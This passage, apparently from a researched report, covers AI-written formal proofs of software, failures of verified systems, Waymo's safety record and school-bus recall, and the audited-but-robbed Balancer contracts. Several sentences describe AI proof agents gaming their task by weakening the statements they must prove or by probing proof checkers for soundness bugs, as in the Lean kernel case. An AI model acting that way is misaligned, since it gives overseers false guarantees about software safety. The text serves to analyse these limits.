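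Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise, but they cite independent measurements. In one study, 89.5% of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics were acceptable Lean, but only 60.5% captured the original meaning. In another, AI-written program specifications left out assumptions, allowed wrong outputs and ruled out correct ones, and AI judges missed a quarter of these failures. Tolmach and Klaus add that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it must prove.

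A formal model of the program can be wrong too. Researchers asked Claude to write one describing how Etcd, a widely used database, keeps copies of its data in agreement. Claude produced essentially the textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. A proof about such a model could be correct without showing anything about the program people run.

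Some projects reduce this risk by testing the formal model against the program. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 copy functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean line by line. They compared each copy with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and a second agent reviewed the work, before anyone tried to prove anything about the copy. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, and the project had produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. But a copy could still differ from the original on an input that nobody tested.

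### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic and Theorem avoided much of this difficulty by starting from tests people had already written and proving properties of compiled code. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service, constantly runs fuzzers on open-source projects. Each project supplies small test programs that pass a string of bytes to part of a library. A test program for an XML library, for instance, might try to read the bytes as an XML file. Each test program serves as an entry point, a place where outside data gets into the library.

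A successful fuzzing run shows that none of the inputs tried caused a failure, while a proof can cover all inputs up to a certain size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, that the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their own code). Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. No amount of fuzzing could have established this, because the number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits.

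The proofs are about machine code for RISC-V, a family of processors. A compiler translates a program's source code into machine code, and a mistake in that translation could make a safe source program unsafe. Proofs about the machine code don't depend on the compiler being correct.

The proofs are also very long. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines, with around 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Anthropic said the work took a few weeks.

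The seL4 operating-system kernel had about 8,700 lines of C in 2009. Kleppmann reports that proving them correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or half a day's work and 23 lines of proof for each line of code. Claude wrote 900 times as many lines of proof in a tiny fraction of the time, but most of its proofs showed only that programs don't crash or misuse memory. That is much weaker than the seL4 proof, which showed that the code does everything its specification requires.

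Claude had to fix a program's faults before it could prove the program safe. OpenNET reports that Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that some of the bugs had escaped detection for years. Where Claude repaired a program, the proof applies to the repaired version, so it doesn't protect a company that still uses the old one.

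Claude also failed to prove some of its targets, and Anthropic published the specifications for them. An important advantage of proof over scanning is that such failures are visible. A detector that misses a flaw gives the same report as it would for a flawless program, whereas a failed proof attempt leaves no proof that could be mistaken for a guarantee. The program might still be safe, as it might be when a sound analyser gives a warning, but the certifier knows that the question is open.

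Two smaller parts of the project covered more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it meets a formal description of how Python behaves. To check the description, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases but differed on several hundred programs. The differences were known edge cases, but the proof alone would not have revealed them.

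### What the proofs leave out

Each of the 239 proofs covers one entry point to a library. If an XML library has one function that reads a whole file and another that reads it piece by piece, a proof about the first doesn't cover a program that calls the second. The guarantee also excludes inputs over 64 MB.

The kind of flaw matters just as much. A library for checking digital signatures could accept every forgery without crashing, and it would still meet the specification unless the test included an assertion that forgeries must fail. A proof would also miss the flaw in the medical database that lets in nurse practitioners, because a program can't be proved to obey a rule that hasn't been written down.

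The proofs also assume a RISC-V processor, a single thread of execution and a program that contains its own copy of every library it needs. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, in programs that load a shared library called glibc when they start. Compiling for another processor produces different machine code, which needs its own proof.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) illustrates how much harder that can be. Zellic and V12, two security companies, proved a security property of a program that runs on x86 Linux and includes glibc. Part of the work involved a routine that compares two pieces of text. A simple RISC-V version has 14 instructions, including four branches, while the highly optimised version that glibc uses on the companies' x86 machine has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. Their theorem still has many conditions.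 It assumes that the program runs on one specific processor, that Linux never refuses certain requests for memory, and that nothing outside interferes with the program. It also allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, before the program's own code has run.

The repaired `lookup` function shows why the assumption of a single thread matters. A second thread might release the table's memory between the test on i and the read, and the function would then read whatever the program had put there instead. Every step of the original proof would still be correct, but the proof would no longer apply, because it assumes that nothing can happen between the test and the read.

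Spectre, the attack that bypassed seL4's secrecy proof, can also defeat the repaired test. An attacker can call `lookup` many times with valid positions, which trains the processor to predict that the test will pass, and then send 5,000. The processor may predict a pass again and read far beyond the table before it has finished checking. It soon discards the result, but if later code has already used the value to choose another place in memory, the attacker may be able to work out the value from small differences in timing. The proof's model described what the instructions compute, but not how long they take or what the processor does before a check finishes.

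Hardware can also fail to behave as designed. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. An attacker who can do this may alter data that a verified program has already checked.

Engineers have started to prove more by using richer models. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used a team of Google DeepMind's AI agents to prove several security properties of the main code library of Signal, the encrypted messaging system. The proofs cover the library's machine code for ARM processors, which was not changed for the purpose. One property is forward secrecy, meaning that someone who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages. This is much closer to what users want from a messaging app than a guarantee that it won't crash. The proofs run to 6.5 million lines and depend on about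 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions, which someone has to trust. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against an approved specification.

### When a proof holds but its conditions don't

Even a strong specification usually has a precondition, something that must be true for the guarantee to apply. In the CPython project, one function counts the numbers in a range, such as every third number from 1 to 100, which is a step of three. Every proof about the function assumes that the step isn't zero. If another part of Python called it with a step of zero, the proofs would still be valid, but they wouldn't cover that call.

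Saxe gives an example in which the precondition depends on events outside the program. Suppose a program downloads data from trusted websites and runs it. Engineers prove that if the data is safe, running it can't read secrets, change protected files or gain extra privileges. If criminals take over one of those websites, the data may no longer be safe, and they can get in even though the theorem is still true.

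A program can check some of its preconditions itself. Testing that a step isn't zero takes one line. Checking that a downloaded program is safe to run is harder, because Rice's theorem rules out a perfect test for safe programs. A sound test could reject every download it can't prove safe, but it would also reject some harmless ones.

Saxe argues that this is a general problem for modern software. Programs depend on services run by other organisations, which don't share their code, so nobody can verify the whole system without simplifying it in ways that could be dangerous. This objection is strongest for software such as a hospital's records system, which might rely on a cloud provider and an outside login service. It is much weaker for a library that only decompresses files, because nearly everything that matters is in the code and the input.

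### Flaws that people have found in verified software

People have attacked and tested verified programs for years, so there is some evidence of where they fail. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes CompCert, a C compiler, as one of the first major successes of large-scale software verification. CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

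In 2011 Yang and colleagues published a test of CompCert and other C compilers using Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, which revealed more than 325 previously unknown bugs. The bugs in CompCert were all in parts that its proofs didn't cover. Years of computing time found no wrong results from its verified parts, which rearrange code to make it faster, although the corresponding parts of other compilers had many bugs.

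Fonseca and colleagues (2017) studied three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate to store data. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results, but none in the verified protocols that keep the computers in agreement. Most of the bugs were at the boundary between verified code and the unverified code that handles the network, files and operating system. Others were in the specifications and in the tools that checked the proofs.

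In a recent case, ten AI agents wrote both lean-zip, a program for compressing and decompressing files, and its proofs in Lean. One of the main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing a file smaller than one gigabyte gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes how its author had Claude attack the program. The author first removed the proofs and documentation, in case Claude would give up if it learned that the code was supposed to have no bugs.

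Claude ran nearly 106 million tests on lean-zip, using 16 fuzzers over about 19 hours, and found no memory errors in the verified code. But it found that a 156-byte file could crash the program if its header listed several exabytes of data, because the program tried to set aside that much memory. The agents had never verified the code at fault, which reads the headers of ZIP files. The theorem about compressing and decompressing wouldn't have helped there, because it applies only to files that lean-zip compressed itself, and an attacker can send any file.

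Claude also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. To store n bytes, a runtime function adds 24 to n and requests that much memory. A 64-bit number can't exceed 2⁶⁴ − 1, and counting past that limit starts again from zero. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, adding 24 gives 23, so the program gets 23 bytes of memory and may then write far more than that. Lean's proofs assume that the runtime is correct, so every verified Lean program that used this function relied on faulty code.

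The proofs in these cases still had value. The verified parts were very hard to break, whereas a clean scan of ordinary code would support a much weaker conclusion. The failures came from parts that someone had trusted without proof, and a buyer told only that the product was "verified" would not have known which parts those were.

Checkers can fail as well. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. Someone using this trick could get the kernel to accept a proof of any statement, including that a vulnerable program is safe. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of receiving a formal report.

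A second, independently written checker had also accepted the proof, because of a different bug. Its developers had fixed that bug a week before the Lean report, but the proof had passed an older version. De Moura concludes that independent checkers still help, since an invalid proof has to exploit a separate bug in each, but that people must keep them up to date. An AI system from OpenAI later found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and the second checker caught all of them.

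Kleppmann wrote that it was virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker. That is still reasonable for accidental mistakes, but an AI model pushed to produce a proof may look for a weakness in the checker as persistently as it would in a browser. A certifier could reduce the risk by using two up-to-date checkers from different teams and rejecting proofs that use unusual features of the language. The Lean bug, for example, could be reached only by sending definitions straight to the kernel, which ordinary proofs don't do.

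### Will verified software become ordinary?

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. Until then, proving the absence of bugs had cost more for most systems than the bugs themselves were expected to cost, and perhaps a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs. If AI wrote the proofs, the hard part would be writing the right specification, which Kleppmann considers far easier and quicker than writing a proof by hand.

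A year later, the first part of the prediction looks right. Besides the work on Signal and the 123 libraries, Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a blockchain project in which proving one property by hand took four person-weeks in July 2025. The team now says it would not be surprised if AI agents could do more than 95% of that proof. Galois argues in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* that if proofs take little enough effort, security may no longer depend on a race to patch the next flaw. Galois sells formal verification, but its argument fits the evidence for memory errors, which need little new specification because their definition is the same in almost every program.

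Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that verification has gone mainstream but wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead name the properties that have been proved. Keles points out that projects such as seL4 and CompCert earned their reputations through years of peer review and use by other researchers, who also found bugs in them. Nobody can give that much attention to the large number of proofs that AI models now produce. A person can easily check a bug report, but before relying on a proof they have to examine the definitions, the machine model and the checker.

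This problem is more serious when more of the trusted material is new for each proof. Leip argues that the processor model and the proof checker require only a one-time effort, because many projects can share them. If 1,000 proofs use the same description of an ARM processor, experts can justify examining it very carefully, and any mistake found can be corrected for all of them. The specification of a particular program is usually much shorter than its proof. But Keles doubts that anyone could write a complete specification for user-facing software, such as a screen layout, where correctness depends partly on taste and users' expectations.

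Size is another obstacle. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as the lower-risk targets, and describes verifying even those as resource-intensive. Firefox is far larger, and its programmers change it constantly. Each change to verified code means repairing the proof or at least rerunning the checker. Its developers could more realistically verify the components that handle dangerous input, such as the code that decodes images, and keep scanning the rest. An attacker who sent a malformed image would then have to find a flaw outside the decoder or a case where the proof's assumptions don't hold.

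## How is an autonomous vehicle judged safe when not every situation can be tested?

Autonomous vehicles already carry passengers on public roads, although nobody has tested them in every situation or proved that they drive safely. The company Waymo, for example, runs driverless taxis in several US cities.

Proving that an autonomous vehicle is safe would require a complete specification of how it should drive, and nobody has one. Even simple rules have exceptions. A good driver will cross a solid line to get round a fallen tree, and will go through a red light if a police officer waves them on. Engineers can't list every exception because situations that nobody thought of keep arising. Familiar conditions also combine in too many ways to test. If a scene is described by 20 features, such as the weather and the position of the nearest cyclist, and each has five possible values, there are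 5²⁰ possible scenes, or about 95 trillion.

### Limiting where the car may drive

Developers narrow the problem by defining an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the vehicle may drive itself. An ODD might cover city streets in one mapped area, at up to 45 mph, when there is no snow. Waymo's cars are at Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation. According to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a Level 4 vehicle does all the driving without needing a human driver, but only within specified conditions.

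A company can also shrink the ODD when it finds a fault. In 2026 Waymo recalled its software because cars might drive into standing water on faster roads. While it worked on a repair, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to NHTSA, the US regulator of vehicle safety. Waymo issued another recall that year because cars might enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep going at speed. NHTSA reports that Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had a fix.

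A car's safety case applies only within its operational design domain (ODD), just as a proof applies only when its preconditions hold. A storm can flood a road in minutes, so the car has to recognise when it has left its ODD. Many unlisted situations also happen inside the ODD, on an ordinary street in good weather.

### How many miles would be enough?

Instead of listing situations, testers could drive a very long way and count the crashes. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research institute RAND, calculates how far they would have to drive. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death to give 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

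That is the best case, because it assumes nobody dies. At the same confidence level, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million.

Stronger claims require far more driving. To measure a fleet's death rate to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If a fleet's death rate really were 20% lower than that of human drivers, a statistical test would have a 50% chance of showing it after 5 billion miles and an 80% chance after 11 billion. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing a 20% reduction in injuries would take 161 million miles.

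Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release. Their mileage figures still hold, but fleets have grown. Quartz (2026) puts Waymo's total at over 220 million miles through March 2026, and Waymo reports 271.3 million through June. The increase of around 50 million miles in three months is more than twice what the imaginary fleet of 100 cars would cover in a year. But Waymo gathered this evidence by running a taxi service, which exposed the public to the risk while the company was measuring it.

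### What a software update does to the record

The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same risk, but a software update can change that risk. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, one participant agrees that assumptions like this are normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful. If a company has driven too few miles to support its claim even under constant risk, the claim is certainly too strong.

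Suppose a software release stays in use for eight weeks and the fleet drives four million miles a week. At the rate for human drivers, those 32 million miles would result in 0.35 deaths on average. A release as dangerous as human drivers would have a 70% chance of causing no deaths in that time, and one three times as dangerous would still have a 35% chance, so the absence of deaths is very weak evidence that a release is as safe as human drivers.

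Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, and explains that splitting them up would weaken the statistics. Pooling is reasonable for measuring how the service has affected road safety so far. It is much less useful for deciding whether the next update is safe, which Waymo assesses separately before release.

Miles driven before a software update are still useful evidence afterwards. If engineers change only how the software recognises cyclists, past experience with the brakes still counts. But somebody has to show that the change affects nothing else, which can be hard in a large program. The same participant in the engineers' discussion suggests asking how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had from the car's design and testing, since nobody would put a car on the road without some confidence in it.

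### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo compares its crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The human figures come from police records for similar streets in the same areas, excluding freeways, with more weight on the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. The comparison includes all crashes, whoever caused them.

| Outcome, through June 2026 | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
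|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The crash counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are approximate and slightly too narrow because they don't include the uncertainty in the human rates.

People don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises its injury crash figure for human drivers to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

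The best independent check comes from Teoh and colleagues, who work with the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They read the reports of 736 crashes involving various companies' vehicles and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers (interval 60% to 75%). The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, it did no better than human drivers. The judgements were subjective, but the overall result agrees with studies that used other methods.

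Injury figures are hard to compare because a driverless car can be empty, while a human-driven car always has someone in it who could get hurt. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, the Waymo was empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes across all US operators and found that someone was injured in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human-driven ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the 28% to 44%, which removed about 42% of the gap. Waymo's best reply is that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injury crashes did.

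In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president accepts that these cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The institute also warns that federal data are too poor to monitor a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate crash rates for its competitors. Teoh and colleagues add that beating the average human driver doesn't make a car "safe", because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

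### Are there enough miles to judge deaths?

Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles to assess their safety in terms of injuries, including serious ones, but not deaths alone. Waymo acknowledges this and doesn't report deaths as a separate category.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are not directly comparable to the 275 million in the RAND calculation, because that figure requires a record without deaths. Waymo's cars had been in at least two fatal crashes by the end of 2025, both apparently caused by other drivers. In San Francisco, a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind and another car then struck the rider.

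A local comparison is fairer than the national death rate. In the data that Teoh and colleagues used, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six over the distance Waymo has driven. If Waymo had exactly two, the chance that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer by luck is about 6%. That is encouraging but slightly above the usual 5% threshold, and a third would raise the chance to 15%.

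The comparison may also favour Waymo. Koopman points out in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that new cars like Waymo's are much better than the average car on the road, which is about 12 years old. Some of the difference in deaths could therefore come from better brakes and bodywork rather than better driving. Zipper (2026) is sceptical of the whole comparison in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. That scepticism is still fair for deaths, but the evidence on injuries is now strong.

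### A fault that the average did not show

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses while children might have been crossing. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car could stop correctly for a school bus, calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on while the red lights were still flashing.

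Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued. In October its engineers noticed that such events were becoming more common and found the cause. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the regulator opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports alerted it. In an email to Waymo, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, cited a letter that documented 19 cases in Austin. Waymo was asked in the letter to keep its cars off the road during the hours when children usually travelled to and from school.

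Waymo tested a repair and installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It filed a formal recall in December. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, but no collisions.

The violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo stopped for a bus and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so human driving is not a perfect standard either. Still, a repair to the car's software could not have prevented the remote worker's mistake.

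On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the repair was complete. The investigation covers 2,895 vehicles (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026), almost three-quarters of Waymo's fleet. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

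This fault could not have shown up in Waymo's crash figures, because it caused no crashes. Even if it had injured children, the overall crash rate might have barely changed. Suppose human drivers would have 1,000 injury crashes over some distance, five of them at school buses. A fleet with three times as many school-bus crashes but 82% fewer of the others would have 194 crashes, still an 81% reduction.

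A software fault can also occur in many vehicles at once. Every affected Waymo had the same software and could make the same mistake on the same morning, whereas a human driver who misunderstands the law on school buses is a danger on one route.

### Testing scenarios instead of miles

Most miles are uneventful, so developers also test difficult situations directly. They use test tracks and simulation to create scenarios such as a child running out from behind a parked van, and vary the speeds and distances thousands of times. A simulated car can face more of these situations in an afternoon than a real car will in years.

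Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Such simulations provide useful evidence about fatal crashes without endangering anyone. But the results depend on how realistically the simulation models sensors and other people's reactions, and they cover only situations that someone chose to include. The school bus repair passed Waymo's validation tests before the company installed it.

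The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as low sun blinding a camera that is working as designed. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers must address known hazardous scenarios by improving the design or narrowing the ODD. They must search for unknown ones through varied road driving, randomised simulation and monitoring after release. The aim is to make the remaining risk acceptably small, and developers don't have to show that no unknown hazards are left.

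How well this works depends on how the unknown hazards are distributed. Suppose a car has ten kinds of dangerous situation, each of which occurs once in a million miles. After ten million miles of testing, engineers will almost certainly have seen and fixed all ten. Now suppose it has 10,000 kinds, each of which occurs once in a billion miles. The car still meets ten dangerous situations per million miles, but ten million miles of testing will reveal only about 100 kinds, and fixing them will remove just 1% of the danger. Engineers would keep finding new problems at almost the same rate, so they could at least tell that many remain.

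### Making the argument explicit

No single test can show that an autonomous vehicle is safe, so companies combine their evidence in a safety case. A safety case is a type of assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should contain. The developer has to state its claims, give the reasoning and evidence for each, and have someone independent assess the result. The standard doesn't prescribe a number of miles to drive or a list of tests to pass.

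A developer might claim that the car will stay stopped for a school bus until the bus's lights go off. To support this claim, the developer would need evidence that the car detects the lights, that no other rule overrides the decision to wait, and that remote workers give correct answers. Writing the argument out this way helps an assessor notice if something is missing. UL 4600 also calls for developers to track measurements that would show a claim to be false, such as the number of buses the car passes per 1,000 encountered.

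Waymo says its safety case is meant to show an "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo breaks down the possible hazards and sets acceptance criteria before deployment. A safety case can still fail if everyone overlooks the same hazard, and the company that wants approval usually writes it, so the quality of the independent assessment matters a great deal.

### Proving that a car keeps its distance

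Parts of driving can be stated precisely enough to prove something. In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules for not causing a crash. One rule gives the minimum safe distance behind another car:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind and w is the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes time ρ to react and, in the worst case, accelerates at a during that time. It then brakes at b or harder, while the car in front brakes no harder than B. The first three terms add up to the distance the car behind needs to stop, and the last term is the distance the car in front covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

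Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, or about 45 mph, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. Then d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. A car that starts at least that far back and brakes as the rule requires cannot hit the car in front, as long as the front car brakes no harder than 8 metres per second squared.

But the proof assumes that the car perceives the road correctly. If its sensors put the car in front 45 metres away when it is really 30, the software will calculate that the gap is safe, and the two cars may collide even though the mathematics is correct. The physical assumptions can fail too. Ice may prevent the car behind from braking at 4 metres per second squared, and if the car in front hits a wall, it will decelerate at much more than the assumed maximum of 8. To reduce perception errors, Mobileye uses separate sensor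 systems so that one can catch another's mistakes, but this helps only to the extent that the systems fail independently.

The rules also cover only collisions. A car could keep a perfect distance from everything around it and still drive past a school bus.

### Who approves the car?

In the United States, no federal agency has to approve a car before it goes on sale. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but not how well software drives. NHTSA can later investigate faults and require recalls, as it did with the school buses. States decide who may operate driverless cars on their roads. California, for example, requires permits for testing and deployment, and another to charge for rides.

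The European Union uses type approval, in which a public authority must approve a model before anyone can sell it. Its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires the manufacturer to describe the ODD, show how it manages safety, and submit to audits and tests. The manufacturer must also report on safety once the vehicles are in use. As first adopted, the regulation limited each type to 1,500 vehicles a year.

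The regulation's suggested target is no more than one death per ten million hours of operation. Demonstrating that through driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, by the rule of three, or 750 million miles at 25 mph. No company could do that before its first approval, so the authority has to rely on the manufacturer's argument, a limited set of tests and later monitoring.

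United Nations vehicle rules apply in countries that adopt them. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, initially at up to 60 km/h and later 130. It requires the system to avoid crashes that a competent and careful human driver could have prevented. In January 2026 a UN working group approved draft rules for automated driving more generally. These would require a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and monitoring after release. Kalra and Paddock had similarly argued ten years earlier that regulators should expect to learn from vehicles in use and revise their rules as the evidence comes in.

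## Why do blockchain contracts that passed audits still get robbed?

Waymo installed its school-bus repair on every affected car in under two weeks, but developers often can't repair a smart contract at all. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a public record that many computers keep identical copies of. The program holds money and moves it according to its own rules, for example to exchange currencies or make loans. No employee approves the payments, so anyone whose request fits the rules gets paid.

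Developers usually publish the code, because customers want to check the rules before they deposit money. Help Net Security's *Open-source benchmark EVMbench tests how well AI agents handle smart contract exploits* notes that contracts on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, are also permanent. This protects customers, since developers who could change the code could change it to pay themselves. Some developers do keep a special key that lets them replace the code to repair flaws, but a thief who gets the key can replace it with malicious code.

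Attackers can read the code too, and a flaw may let them take money immediately, whereas someone who steals a hospital's records still has to sell them or demand a ransom. Attackers may not even need money of their own, because they can use a flash loan, in which a contract lends someone millions of dollars on condition that they repay it within the same transaction. If they don't, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, so the lender doesn't lose the money. DefiLlama's running list of thefts, *Crypto hacks* (2026), includes one on 4 December in which the attacker borrowed $50 million this way to steal about $33,800.

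### What an audit covers

Contracts may be impossible to repair after release, so developers pay security firms to audit them beforehand. The two sides first agree on a scope, which names the exact version of the code and the files to review. The firm's engineers then read the code and run tools such as fuzzers on it. Their report lists each problem with its severity and a suggested repair.

Audits do find serious flaws. Trail of Bits' *Balancer v3* (2024) summarises a six-week audit of a contract system for exchanging currencies. The audit found 21 issues, including three of high severity that would each have let someone drain the system's central store of money. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), who work for the auditing firm OpenZeppelin, report that the firm has found more than 700 critical or high-severity flaws before release.

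An audit report also lists what the engineers did not review, and usually includes a warning that they can't guarantee the code is free of flaws. Customers may never see those pages, and they can't tell from the word "audited" on a website whether the audit covered the version now holding their money.

### Balancer and the rounding step everyone had seen

On 3 November 2025 attackers robbed Balancer v2, the previous version of that system. AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack* gives Balancer's final figures of $121.1 million stolen and $45.7 million protected or recovered. *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation* (Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) gives an early estimate of $128.64 million and reports that the theft took less than 30 minutes.

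The attackers exploited a rounding error. The pools they robbed held assets of nearly equal value, such as ether (Ethereum's currency) and a token worth slightly more than ether. To compare the two, the contract multiplied an amount by an exchange rate and dropped any fraction. Contracts count ether in units of a billionth of a billionth, so this normally loses nothing that anyone would notice. But Brener and colleagues show what happened when the attackers traded just 17 of these units at a rate of about 1.058:

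17 × 1.058 ≈ 17.99, which the contract rounded down to 17.

The contract ignored the whole 5.8% adjustment and charged the attackers too little. The attackers first nearly emptied the pool with large trades, so that a single unit mattered. Then they repeated a cycle of three trades, one to set up the error, one to exploit it and one to reset the pool. Balancer let customers make a long series of trades and settle only the net result at the end, so the attackers didn't need to own the assets they were trading.

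The rounding step was harmless when the developers wrote it. The original pools multiplied only by whole powers of ten, to adjust for different numbers of decimal places, and that leaves no fraction to drop. The developers warned in a code comment that there would be no rounding error unless someone replaced the function that supplied the multiplier. In July 2021 they began adding pools that replaced this function to include exchange rates. They later removed the warning from the comment and kept only the statement that the effect should be minimal.

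Four firms reviewed parts of Balancer v2. Brener and colleagues describe OpenZeppelin's audits, and Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) describes that firm's own:

| Review | What it covered | What happened to the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| OpenZeppelin, February–March 2021 | The original pools and the central store of money | The flaw did not exist yet |
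| Trail of Bits, April 2021 | The code as it stood that month | The flaw did not exist yet, but the firm found similar ones |
| OpenZeppelin, August–September 2021 | Changes to one of the original pool types | Newly added pools were outside the scope |
| Trail of Bits, October 2021 | One of the new pool types | The firm reported the rounding problem, with "undetermined severity" |
| Trail of Bits, September 2022 | The pool type that attackers later robbed | The mathematics library was outside the scope |

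All five audit reports could be accurate even though the system lost $121 million. The flaw came from combining an old rounding step with a new kind of pool, and none of these audits covered that combination in the pools that attackers later robbed.

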